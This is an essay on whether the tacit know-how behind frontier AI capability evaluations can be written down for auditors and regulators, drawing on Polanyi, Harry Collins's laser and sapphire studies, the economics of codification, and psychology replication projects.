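# Can frontier AI safety know-how be written down for auditors and regulators?

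## What tacit knowledge is and why AI oversight may depend on it

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) test their models for dangerous abilities and publish reports on the results. Suppose a regulator receives one of these reports. The company asked its newest model to complete a series of tasks that involved breaking into computer networks. The model failed nearly all of them, and the company concluded that the model cannot do this kind of work. The report gives the tasks, the number of attempts and the scores, and the regulator has to decide whether the test was good enough to support the conclusion.

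A low test score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show everything it can do in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Someone who has run many such tests might look at the records and suspect at once that the model kept failing because of a faulty tool, while a careful reader without that experience could find nothing wrong.

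Can a newcomer learn that suspicion from a manual, or only by working beside people who already have it? Philosophers and sociologists of science have debated this kind of question since the 1950s. They call knowledge tacit when it passes between people through contact but they have not put it, or cannot put it, into words, diagrams or formulas. Codification is the attempt to put such know-how into documents, standards, checklists or software that a stranger can use without that contact.

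### Who needs to know what

Evaluators design and run the tests. Many work for the companies that build the models. Others work in specialist nonprofits such as METR, or in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them. An auditor is an outside person or body that checks a company's safety claims against evidence or a standard. A regulator has legal powers. The European Commission's AI Office, for instance, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The jobs overlap, and one organisation may do more than one.

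An evaluator has to be able to write the tasks, build the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) and notice when a score looks too low to be accurate. An auditor may never build a scaffold, but has to tell a careful test from a careless one and know which missing details to ask for. A regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough and whose judgement to trust, and write rules that will still make sense for next year's models. So the regulator needs less hands-on skill than the evaluator, but how much less is hard to say without a closer look at what the skill consists of.

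### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how.

Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains how this can happen. A person doing something skilful attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the bat; looking at the bat spoils the stroke. He knows the parts only through what they contribute to the stroke, so he cannot list them. Motion studies can identify some of them afterwards, and Polanyi granted that this helps in training. But a learner who has mastered every part still has to learn how to combine them, and must discover for himself what the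 instructor cannot put into words.

Polanyi thought that judgement works in the same way as bodily skill, and his point about judgement matters more for oversight. Medical students learn the symptoms of each disease from textbooks, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. Specialists in classifying insects need years of practice. Polanyi wrote that both "acquire much diagnostic knowledge that they could not learn from books". A regulator reading a test report is in much the same position as a medical student reading a textbook.

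Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge is ambiguous in an important way. *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide from the London School of Economics, distinguishes a weak reading of it from a strong one. On the weak reading, people can follow the rules of a skill without being able to state them, but somebody else might state them one day, while on the strong reading nobody ever could. Polanyi seems to have held both views. He wrote that an art that goes unused for a generation is lost altogether, which suggests the strong reading, but also that expert judgement survives in science only where nobody has managed to replace it with a measurement, which suggests the weak one.

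The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a creature can know how to do something without being able to explain how, but that an explanation must exist and a good psychology should supply it. The LSE guide's reply is that a machine that matches a person's performance may work differently inside, so a description of the machine need not describe the person. Even if Fodor is right, an explanation that exists only in principle doesn't help a regulator who must make a decision this month.

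### Five things a visit can pass on

The sociologist Harry Collins took the idea of tacit knowledge from philosophy and used it to study laboratories. Beginning with *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of scientists copying a new kind of laser, he examined what physicists can learn from one another's papers and what they learn only in person. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he sorted the knowledge people pass on during laboratory visits into five kinds.

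Concealed knowledge is what an expert could write down but holds back, or leaves out because a journal has no room. A cook conceals knowledge by leaving an ingredient out of a published recipe. An AI company does the same when it withholds its best prompts, whether to stay ahead of competitors or to avoid helping people who would misuse them.

Mismatched salience occurs when an expert unintentionally leaves something out because they do not realise the learner needs to be told, and the learner does not know to ask. For example, a friend giving directions might say "turn left at the church" but forget to mention a fork before it because they have driven past it for twenty years. In a new and difficult experiment, countless things might matter, and two people can easily focus on different ones.

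Ostensive knowledge has to be taught by pointing, showing or touching. A baker can tell an apprentice that dough should be elastic, but "elastic" covers a wide range, so the apprentice needs to feel the dough to learn how elastic it should be.

Unrecognised knowledge is odder. The expert does something in a certain way without knowing that it matters, the visitor copies the habit, and neither of them notices that anything important has changed hands. The working-paper version of Collins's study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), offers the varnish that Stradivarius used and passed on to apprentices, whose importance people had only just come to see. (The published version drops the varnish and points readers to the wider discussion of how Italian violins were made.)

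Collins called the last kind uncognised, or perhaps uncognisable. People produce well-formed sentences in their native language without knowing how, and they learn to do it by growing up among speakers. Collins set aside the dispute over whether science will one day fully explain such abilities. New experiments keep appearing, and until each is fully understood, some of the skill can be passed on only in person. If that is right, a field that stays at the frontier always has some tacit knowledge, even if each piece eventually gets written down.

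These kinds of tacit knowledge need different remedies. A law that obliges companies to disclose their methods can bring out concealed knowledge. It does little for mismatched salience, because even an honest company will leave out what it thinks too obvious to mention. It can do nothing for unrecognised knowledge, since people cannot disclose what they do not know they are doing. To find that knowledge, someone has to run the test in different ways and see which differences change the result.

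Tim Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether an unnoticed habit counts as knowledge. It uses one of Collins's own examples, in which scientists copied a short wire from a working laser without any idea that its length was important. Something useful passed between laboratories, but it is unclear whether anyone knew it. The objection is fair for a theory of knowledge, but it matters less to an auditor, whose test will give the wrong result without the habit, whether or not the habit counts as knowledge.

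### How a craft becomes routine

Collins described four ways a craft becomes routine. In the first, people talk, visit and watch until what was not obvious becomes obvious, which deals with concealed, mismatched and ostensive knowledge. In the second, the science improves, so experts find out what they had been doing right and can write it down. In the third, the skill spreads from person to person, as a language does, until many people have it, though still nobody can state it. In the fourth, somebody builds the skill into a device. For example, photographers once judged exposure by eye and experience, but an automatic camera's light meter and chip now do it for anyone who presses the button.

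Only better science and packaged devices, such as a camera's light meter, let a complete stranger do the work without meeting an expert. Ready-made test suites are packaged devices for AI, and anyone with some programming skill can run them. But AI models change from year to year, whereas the sunlight a camera meter measures does not. A suite that worked well on last year's model may work poorly on this year's, and running it does not teach the user to recognize the problem.

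### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins later came to think that the earlier work had conflated different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) reclassifies tacit knowledge by the reason it is tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins put it when answering reviewers in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Someone is keeping it secret (concealed knowledge) or has not realised that the other person needs to hear it (mismatched salience). People can make any piece of it explicit if they take the trouble, at least a bit at a time.

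Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work, and cycling is the standard example. According to Polanyi's formula, a cyclist moving at speed v corrects a lean of angle α by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by calculating this on the move, but a robot with faster reactions might, so Collins counts this part of cycling as knowledge that people can make explicit.

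Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or a group, and individuals acquire it by living in that group. Cycling in traffic requires it, because a cyclist has to know what other road users expect and will tolerate. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baking, but the people who eat bread judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, makes the same point about medicine. Using a flow chart to diagnose a rash depends on the patient having thought the rash worth a visit, and on the doctor being able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn and so choose the right chart. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that this is not a prophecy.

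That caution was wise, because AI models now write fluent sentences, which was Collins's example of an ability that people pick up only from other people. But what a model has learned is stored in billions of numbers, which nobody can translate into a set of rules for a person to follow.

Testing AI models takes little bodily skill, so the tacit knowledge that matters for oversight is mostly either relational or collective. If what evaluators know is largely relational, disclosure rules, longer reports and patient interviews would get most of it written down. If it is largely collective, meaning that evaluators share a sense of what counts as a serious attempt or a suspicious result, outsiders will have to spend time with them to learn it.

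Asking the evaluators will not settle which kind of tacit knowledge it is. Collins points out that all the kinds feel alike to the person who lacks them, since each seems to require the company of someone who knows. Henry and colleagues offer a little evidence from medicine. They filmed routine doctor's visits, played the recordings back to the doctors and patients, and interviewed them. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things people had not noticed at the time. The method favours this kind of knowledge, because an interview can only collect what people can put into words once it is shown to them. Still, the study suggests that a second look with a good interviewer recovers more than experts might expect.

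Collins finds relational knowledge the least theoretically interesting of the three kinds of tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks this kind, including secrets, deserves more attention. Lynch's view is the better one for AI oversight, because the companies under supervision have commercial reasons to withhold what they know, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they are unable to explain something or would rather not.

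### The economists' reply

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) suspected that most talk of tacit knowledge was a mistake. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* offers what they called a sceptical economist's guide to the subject. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* sets out their argument step by step.

Cowan and colleagues base their argument on the idea of a codebook, an authorised dictionary that lets members of a group read one another's documents. They separate knowledge that people have already put into words, knowledge that they could put into words but have not, and knowledge that nobody can put into words. They call the third kind "not very interesting" and concentrate on the second. An observer can easily mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge, because researchers in a mature field may know their codebook so well that they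 never open it. A visiting sociologist who sees no manual on the bench may conclude that the knowledge is tacit, when everyone read the manual years ago. Cowan and colleagues thought that many celebrated studies of tacit knowledge contained this error.

In other cases no codebook exists. The group may not need one because nobody disagrees about how to do the work. If people do disagree, a recognized authority may write a codebook to settle the matter. Without such an authority, the group tends to follow whichever guru it trusts. AI evaluation probably includes examples of each.

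Why, then, do people leave so much unwritten? Because writing it down costs more than it returns. As simple arithmetic, let F be the cost of producing a manual, m the yearly cost of keeping it up to date, T the number of years it stays in use, n the number of readers, and s what each reader saves by not having to learn in person. The manual pays when

n × s > F + m × T

A hypothetical manual that takes 1,000 hours to write and 500 hours a year to maintain, and that lasts two years, must save its readers 2,000 hours in total to break even. That is two hours each for a thousand readers but 200 hours each for ten, and it may be quicker to invite ten readers to visit.

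F is large in a new field, where people must first agree on concepts and vocabulary, and m is large where the work keeps changing. Kimble also reports from this literature that investment in codebooks should bring increasing returns when the subject is stable, such as a physical process, but only constant returns when it depends on shifting social interaction. Frontier AI evaluation has few outside readers, an unsettled vocabulary and subject matter that changes with every new model. The economists' theory therefore predicts that evaluators will have written down rather little of what they know, even if all of it could be put into words, and that they would write down more if more auditors needed to read it.

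A company may not find it worthwhile to write down its methods even when doing so would be well worth it for society, because the company bears the cost while auditors and the public get much of the benefit. Competitors may benefit too because, as Kimble notes, written know-how is easier to imitate.

Other scholars answered the economists within a few years. In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) objected that Cowan and colleagues had blurred the difference between knowing facts and having skills. They also objected to sorting knowledge into codifiable and non-codifiable, because most useful knowledge is a mixture that people can rarely write down in full without losing something. Their third objection was that Cowan and colleagues had assumed codification is always progress. In *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit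 knowledge*, Nightingale (2003) traced the errors to the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described thought at the level of an abstract programme. Nightingale argued that this description leaves out the biological processes that cause a person to know something.

Written procedures can leave out knowledge that people need to do the work. Kimble recalls that Xerox's early attempts to manage its knowledge recorded how the company thought people should do their work and ignored what they had learned in practice, which later proved vital. A checklist for AI evaluations could have the same flaw. It might require developers to give the model suitable tools, and every developer might tick the box, but how to judge which tools are suitable would remain unwritten.

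The economists seem right that the lack of a manual is poor evidence that nobody could write one, a point sociologists are prone to forget. The economists' critics are more convincing about what a reader gets from the manual. Cowan and colleagues partly concede this when they accept that what is codified for one person may be tacit for another and incomprehensible to a third, who could easily be a newly appointed regulator.

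### Judging a practice without performing it

Collins and a fellow sociologist, Robert Evans, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and judge that work fluently without being able to do it. Collins's *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004) places interactional expertise between book knowledge and practical skill. A good science journalist, or the manager of a large scientific project who trained in another discipline, may have interactional expertise.

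Collins had spent years doing fieldwork among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In an experiment that *Nature* described in 2006, Collins and a working physicist answered the same questions about gravitational-wave physics, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell from the written answers which of the two was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

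If auditors can reach that level, they may not need to be able to run a frontier evaluation themselves. They would need to follow an evaluator's account of one, ask difficult questions about it and recognise weak answers. The experiment also suggests a way to check whether auditors have reached that level, by asking them and evaluators the same questions and seeing whether other evaluators can tell the answers apart.

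People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, and reading their publications is not enough. This fits with Collins's first study, where he recalls describing the learning as more like picking up a new language than gathering bits of information. Under the proposal, auditors would not have to do laboratory work themselves, but they would still need to spend a great deal of time with the people who do.

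Fluency also has limits. Collins's written answers about physics do not show that he could have spotted a fault in an actual experiment that nobody had mentioned, which an auditor may have to do. People can hardly pass on knowledge in conversation if they don't recognise that they have it, because they won't think to bring it up. Those who learn to talk about a practice from the firms they supervise may also pick up the firms' outlook. Scholars of regulation call this drift towards a firm's interests or outlook regulatory capture.

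### What to look for in a transfer of know-how

Physicists, weapons designers, laboratory biologists, bank supervisors and aircraft inspectors have all had to pass difficult know-how to people who lacked it. Their histories can help AI regulators. The questions to ask about each are what the experts wrote down, whether an outsider could use it, and what knowledge spread only when people moved. Knowledge that seems tacit may be something the experts kept secret, something they overlooked, or something they could not put into words, and a disclosure rule will bring out only what was kept secret.

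It can also be hard to tell whether the transfer worked. A copied laser is easy to check because it either produces a beam or does not, but checking is much harder when nobody knows the right result in advance. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. Scientists judge whether an experiment was done well by whether it gave the right answer, but they need a well-done experiment to find out what the right answer is. The regulator with the reassuring report faces the same problem, since the report may show the same failures whether the model cannot break into networks or the test failed to bring out that ability.

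The last question is how much money and expert time it takes to share this knowledge, and how much doing so exposes secrets or reduces auditors' independence. An auditor who spends a month beside a company's evaluators might learn more than any document could teach, but might also become slower to doubt them.

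## Copying a laser and a sapphire measurement

In 1970 Harry Collins was a master's student in sociology at the University of Essex, where physicists were trying to build a new kind of laser. For his dissertation, he decided to find out how people learned to make one. He continued the work as a doctoral student at Bath and published it in 1974 as *The TEA Set*.

The laser was a good choice because anyone could tell whether one worked. In *Harry's Code*, Collins recalled to Jomisko (2013) that a builder could point the beam at a lump of concrete and see whether the concrete smoked.

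### The TEA laser

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". In a gas laser, an electric current gives energy to the gas, which releases it as a beam of light. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power by using gas at higher pressure. The current needs to spread evenly through the gas, but at high pressure it tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning.

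The TEA laser avoids this by using pulses of current too short for an arc to form. It also sends them across the laser rather than along it, so they have less gas to cross and need less voltage. Mirli Books' *A wide bandwidth detection and display system*, a former builder's description, gives the voltage as tens of kilovolts across a centimetre or so of carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. The laser produced infrared pulses of megawatt power, each a few hundred nanoseconds long.

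A Canadian defence research laboratory, which Collins called "Origin", first ran a TEA laser early in 1968. It kept the device classified for two years and announced it in January 1970, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere of pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments of the kind any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

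By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. Five were university departments and two belonged to the government. He found them by asking at each one who else was doing the same work. To check that he had missed none, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications for research grants, and looked for papers that cited the original ones. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four and the citations one, all already on his list. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

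Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those sources included unpublished drafts and internal reports as well as journal articles. Everyone who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

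Contact did not guarantee success either. People often came home from a visit, built a laser that didn't work, and had to telephone or go back. Collins mapped twelve transfers of know-how that had helped a laboratory build its first lasers. Four involved somebody moving for a longer stay, for instance as a visiting fellow or a student. Most of the twelve grew out of earlier exchanges or personal acquaintance. One came about because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of somebody who worked in a different part of the other laboratory.

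Some of the difficulty came from secrecy. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contained enough to show that its authors had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Nobody refused visitors entry, but a host might show them only part of the equipment, or answer their questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins got people to admit to this tactic only by asking detailed technical questions, which an auditor without technical knowledge could not have done.

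The British universities saw one another as competitors and shared very little. When Collins told one laboratory about useful progress at another, the first did not try to contact the second. The only British laboratory that helped freely was a government defence establishment he called "Grimbledon", which was so far ahead that it had little to lose by sharing.

Teaching in person used up a lot of expert time. Grimbledon became harder to reach as enquiries mounted. One of the laser's inventors reckoned that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that demand for lectures and conference appearances stopped his development work for a full year.

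### What a circuit diagram leaves out

Collins described the best-known fault many years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A TEA laser stores its electricity in a large, heavy capacitor, and a wire, or lead, connects the capacitor to the upper of two electrodes. People who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to raise the capacitor close to that electrode. Those with only a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work.

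The length matters because of inductance, the tendency of a wire to oppose changes in the current through it. A longer wire has more of it. In a simple circuit with little resistance, a capacitor of capacitance C discharging through an inductance L produces a current that peaks after a time

t = (π/2) × √(L × C)

Quadrupling the inductance therefore doubles the time the current takes to peak. A TEA laser needs very short pulses because a slower pulse gives an arc time to form. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them, and the people who drew the diagrams did not know the distance mattered.

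Collins had already found similar cases in 1974. A scientist at Origin noticed, thanks to past experience, that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which everyone had thought insignificant. In another case, the written information was more exact than the work required. One design needed electrodes with a special curved surface, and the laboratory that developed it supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimated that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had complete success with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, as did an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

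The builders could not have written a full set of instructions, because they did not fully understand their own lasers. One developer had four conflicting theories of how his design worked. A British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Collins later followed a physicist named Harrison, who had built a working TEA laser and wanted a second one like it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts that building the second was surprisingly difficult, even though Harrison had explicit instructions and his own laser to copy. An expert who has done something once may still not know which parts of what he did were necessary.

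### How long a sapphire rings

Collins found his second case among physicists who were designing detectors for gravitational waves. The detectors use mirrors, and the mirrors need to be made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, like a good bell. Such a material vibrates at a very pure pitch, so its own vibrations are less likely to mix with the signal. Physicists measure this property by the quality factor, or Q, which is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. For an object that vibrates f times a second, the vibration falls to half its original size after

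t = 0.22 × Q / f seconds

For about 20 years a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported values of Q in sapphire as high as 4×10⁸. The crystals in question vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 4×10⁸ means that the ringing took some 37 minutes to fall by half. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to repeat the measurement, and until the summer of 1999 none of them got above about 5×10⁷, which corresponds to less than five minutes. (Collins wrote that ringing times could be tens of years, which cannot be right for these crystals. Physicists had commented on the paper, so even a very well-informed outsider's slip can get past experts.)

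To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire, clamps the ends of the loop above it, and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field makes the cylinder vibrate. The experimenter then switches the field off and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade.

Almost anything that goes wrong makes Q look too low. The crystal can lose energy to the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, but hardly anything can feed energy into it by accident at exactly the right frequency. The losses add up:

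1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else)

If the crystal's true value was 4×10⁸ and a laboratory measured 5×10⁷, its apparatus was losing seven times as much energy as the crystal itself. So a low reading could mean poor sapphire or a poor set-up, just as a low score in an AI test can mean a weak model or a weak test. A high reading was much harder to get by mistake, although Collins noted that it would have been easy to fake one.

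Western physicists had reasons to doubt the Russian figures. They had few personal ties with Russian laboratories and found it hard to judge which ones were good. They also could not rule out that the figures depended on the particular crystals used. Early Russian work on sapphire had been for missile guidance, and the Moscow group apparently did nothing to discourage the idea that it had special military samples.

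### Trust came first

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins called "Checkhov", worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q, and the Glasgow physicists never saw anyone else obtain one. But within a few days of arriving in Moscow they were convinced that the Russian results were right, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked.

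Checkhov had left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of hanging it. The best they could get was about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to Checkhov, he looked in his notebooks and replied that this particular piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarked that in research on the paranormal, such a sequence would almost count as disproof. The leader of the Glasgow team remained confident. When Collins pressed him for his reasons, he said that when Checkhov predicted a change would make the reading better or worse, it did.

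Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and he and the Glasgow team spent about 90 hours in the laboratory in one week. In the middle of June they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first such result in the West. A crystal grown in America gave a similar figure, which removed the suspicion that the Russians had special sapphire. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The result was at least twice the previous Western best, though the figure Collins reported is below the highest Moscow claimed.

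The Glasgow group trusted the result about a year before they could reproduce it, and they kept trying because they trusted it. Checkhov's successful predictions were real evidence of skill, but a week of working closely with likeable, hard-working people could also have made the visitors believe a wrong result. Only the later measurements showed that they had judged well. An inspector who leaves a company impressed by its staff does not yet have that kind of confirmation.

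The Glasgow group learned patience, above all, from Checkhov. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been inclined to accept it as the answer, while Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days. To save time, he did most runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time of two and a half hours, and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement. He hung the crystals on very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire.

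The thread also had to be greasy. Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they did not say how much fat to use. Checkhov sometimes ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists tried this and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

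The same book contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. The length was meant literally, but nobody could tell that from the drawing, and readers could easily take it for a simplified sketch.

### When nobody knows the right answer

In 1972, while still working on the laser study, Collins drove around North America interviewing scientists in other fields, including a group looking for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had announced that his detector had found them, and others were building detectors to check. Collins had planned to trace how the skill of building a detector spread, as he had done with the laser. Near the end of the trip, he realised that he could not do this for the detectors, because he had no way to tell which ones worked.

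He thought at first that he had ruined his doctorate. About half an hour later, as he recalled in Times Higher Education's *My Eureka Moment*, he realized that the scientists had the same problem. If a new detector found nothing, there might be no waves to find, or the detector might be faulty. His idea of the experimenters' regress developed from this problem.

A little probability shows why the regress is so hard to escape. Suppose a laboratory tries to copy a disputed result, and let s be the chance that it would succeed if the result were real. If the result is not real, assume that the laboratory is certain to fail. After one failure,

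new odds that the result is real = old odds × (1 − s)

A failed copy cuts the odds to a tenth of their previous value if the laboratory is highly skilled (s = 0.9), but only to nine-tenths if it is a beginner (s = 0.1). A failed copy is therefore strong evidence only if the laboratory was skilled. People normally judge skill by whether a laboratory gets right answers, but in a real dispute nobody agrees on what the right answer is.

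The regress doesn't arise for the TEA laser because everyone knew that such lasers existed, so if a copy produced no beam, the copy was at fault. With sapphire, a low reading could mean either a poor crystal or a poor measurement. But a high reading was difficult to obtain by accident, so one counted for more than years of low ones. A detection of Weber's gravitational waves was not similarly convincing, because a faulty detector could register a false signal as easily as miss a real one.

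For most physicists, the argument over Weber's results ended around 1975. According to a Cardiff University summary, the individual experiments were ambiguous, and the change came when Richard Garwin published a flatly negative verdict and others followed. Weber and his supporters never accepted it. Physics Today reports Collins's view that critics also had to persuade their colleagues that Weber had made statistical mistakes. Collins calls such an ending a social agreement. That description is fair but incomplete, because other people can check for statistical mistakes without a better detector.

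Trial and Error, a blog on scientific method, points out that defenders of a result can blame a failed copy on more than a lack of skill. They can also say that the copy used the wrong instrument, or that the effect appears only under certain conditions, and any of these excuses may be correct.

### Reporting how hard it was

At the end of the sapphire paper, Collins suggested that scientists add a few lines on how hard a result was to get, which he called a second-order measure of skill. Scientists describe their experiments as though they were effortless, so a reader who fails after a week cannot tell whether a week was enough. In his invented example, a team needed 17 months and about 165 runs of around a day each to get its first success. The team now usually needs about seven two-hour runs for each new sample, with a range of one to 13.

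These figures would help a reader interpret a failure. As a very rough estimate, we can treat the 165 runs as independent attempts, each with a one in 165 chance of success. A newcomer who stopped after 20 runs would have had only about one chance in nine of succeeding, even if the result is real. One who failed 500 times would have had a 95% chance of succeeding by then, and would have good reason to doubt the claim. This estimate is crude, because people learn as they go and real attempts are not independent, but it is still more useful than having no estimate.

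The proposal takes almost no effort to follow, and AI evaluators could do so by stating how many attempts and how many weeks it took to get a model to perform. But Collins conceded that, under current conventions, admitting to so much difficulty would look like weakness. Someone whose result is wrong could also use the same kind of statement to explain away every failed attempt to copy it, so the figures are useful only if the reader already has some reason to believe the person reporting them.

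### How far the two studies can be pushed

The laser study covers one device and seven British laboratories, and the sapphire study covers one collaboration. Collins himself called the laser set untypical of science and "probably untypically suitable for illustrating my thesis", because the field was new and depended on visible equipment. His finding that learning to build the laser was like learning a language also matched the idea he started with.

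A more serious problem is that neither study assigned some laboratories to read the papers and others to visit. The laboratories that arranged visits had read the papers too, and they tended to have useful contacts and something to offer in return. Collins said that several laboratories tried to manage without contact, but he didn't give a number. The pattern is striking, but we can't tell from it how much of the success came from the visits themselves.

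People can also succeed without a visit. Collins accepted that a laboratory could reinvent the laser. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with one of the designs. In July 1999, a month after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group reported briefly that it too had confirmed the Russian sapphire results, using tungsten wire.

Many of the missing details could have been written down once somebody had noticed them. "Keep the lead from the capacitor short" and "hang the crystal on the shortest thread you can" are each one sentence, and the vacuum for trial runs is a number. The right amount of grease is harder to specify, because the Glasgow physicists judged it by eye from the band left on the crystal, but a determined laboratory might have photographed good and bad examples. In the terms of the earlier classification, most of what passed between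 these laboratories was concealed, overlooked or unrecognised, and very little was permanently impossible to put into words.

By 1974 at least one group had tried to write everything down. Collins mentions an article with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, and began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt had turned out. The article had evidently given the laboratory most of what it needed, but its staff still wanted to talk to somebody who had built one.

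In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch finds a tension between the realism behind Collins's idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism of his other work. Saying that a laboratory lacked the skill to build a laser assumes there was a fact about what would work, but in Collins's account of disputed science, agreement settles such facts. The two positions are compatible enough for an auditor's purposes. An independent check, such as whether the laser can make concrete smoke, can show whether the skill has been passed on, and without such a check people will argue about it.

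### Psychologists repeat old experiments

In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) examined whether any of this changed once scientists began to publish their full protocols, data and computer code. They followed 16 Dutch projects, funded by a special programme, that repeated earlier studies, mostly in psychology. They interviewed the 16 project leaders and about 20 other researchers, observed six of the projects and collected about 200 documents.

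Many of the researchers had expected to follow the original instructions but found that they could not. One, "Celine", thought the paper she was repeating was very well reported, but said her team could not have reproduced its analysis without talking to the authors. Modern protocols had gaps too. A laboratory manager on several large joint projects had to hold a video meeting with one protocol's authors to go through what it meant. Another researcher asked students to repeat some of her own published studies, and they usually failed.

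People learned some of the skill by example. In one project an assistant had to act in a "strict and cold" manner so that the participants would feel stressed. She learned to do this by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants, so that they knew how it felt. These observations support Collins, but Brenninkmeijer and colleagues chose the material for this article that bore most directly on his ideas. They also did not measure whether teams that talked to the original authors got better results than teams that did not.

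A larger set of psychology experiments provides suggestive evidence. Before a big project repeated published studies, its members rated how much expertise each one would take to copy. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* reports that the original results were similar whatever the rating, but that the repeated results clustered around zero for studies needing moderate or high expertise. The teams may have lacked the skill, even though many of the original researchers had helped design the new versions. Or delicate experiments may be more likely to produce findings that were never real. The pattern fits both explanations, so this is another case of the experimenters' regress.

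The Dutch study revises Collins's account of when the arguing takes place. He had watched scientists argue after the results came in, but the psychologists did most of their arguing beforehand, through pre-registration, which means publishing a study's plan and the rules for judging its results before collecting any data. One team was repeating an experiment in which 98% of participants had behaved as predicted. Some members wanted to count anything above 75% as a successful copy, while one preferred 50%. They settled on 75%, partly because they thought reviewers would be happier with it. An auditor and an AI company could likewise agree before a test what result would count as a pass.

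Pre-registration made some later quarrels less likely, but researchers still could not tell from it whether a failure was their own fault. After a negative result, some went back to their data to look for conditions under which the effect might still appear. Few drew any conclusion about the theory behind the original experiment. In one multi-laboratory project, the results met the registered criteria in most but not all of the laboratories. One team member thought the criteria had been too strict and the experiment had really worked everywhere, while another insisted that they had to report what they had registered. They agreed about the data but argued for a long time over how to word the paper.

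## Keeping nuclear weapons expertise alive without tests

The builders of Collins's laser could test it on a lump of concrete. American nuclear weapons designers could check their work just as plainly, by setting off an underground explosion in the Nevada desert, until Congress stopped the tests in 1992. The weapons have stayed in service and continued to age. The laboratories now have to state every year whether the weapons would still work, while the people who learned from the explosions have been retiring.

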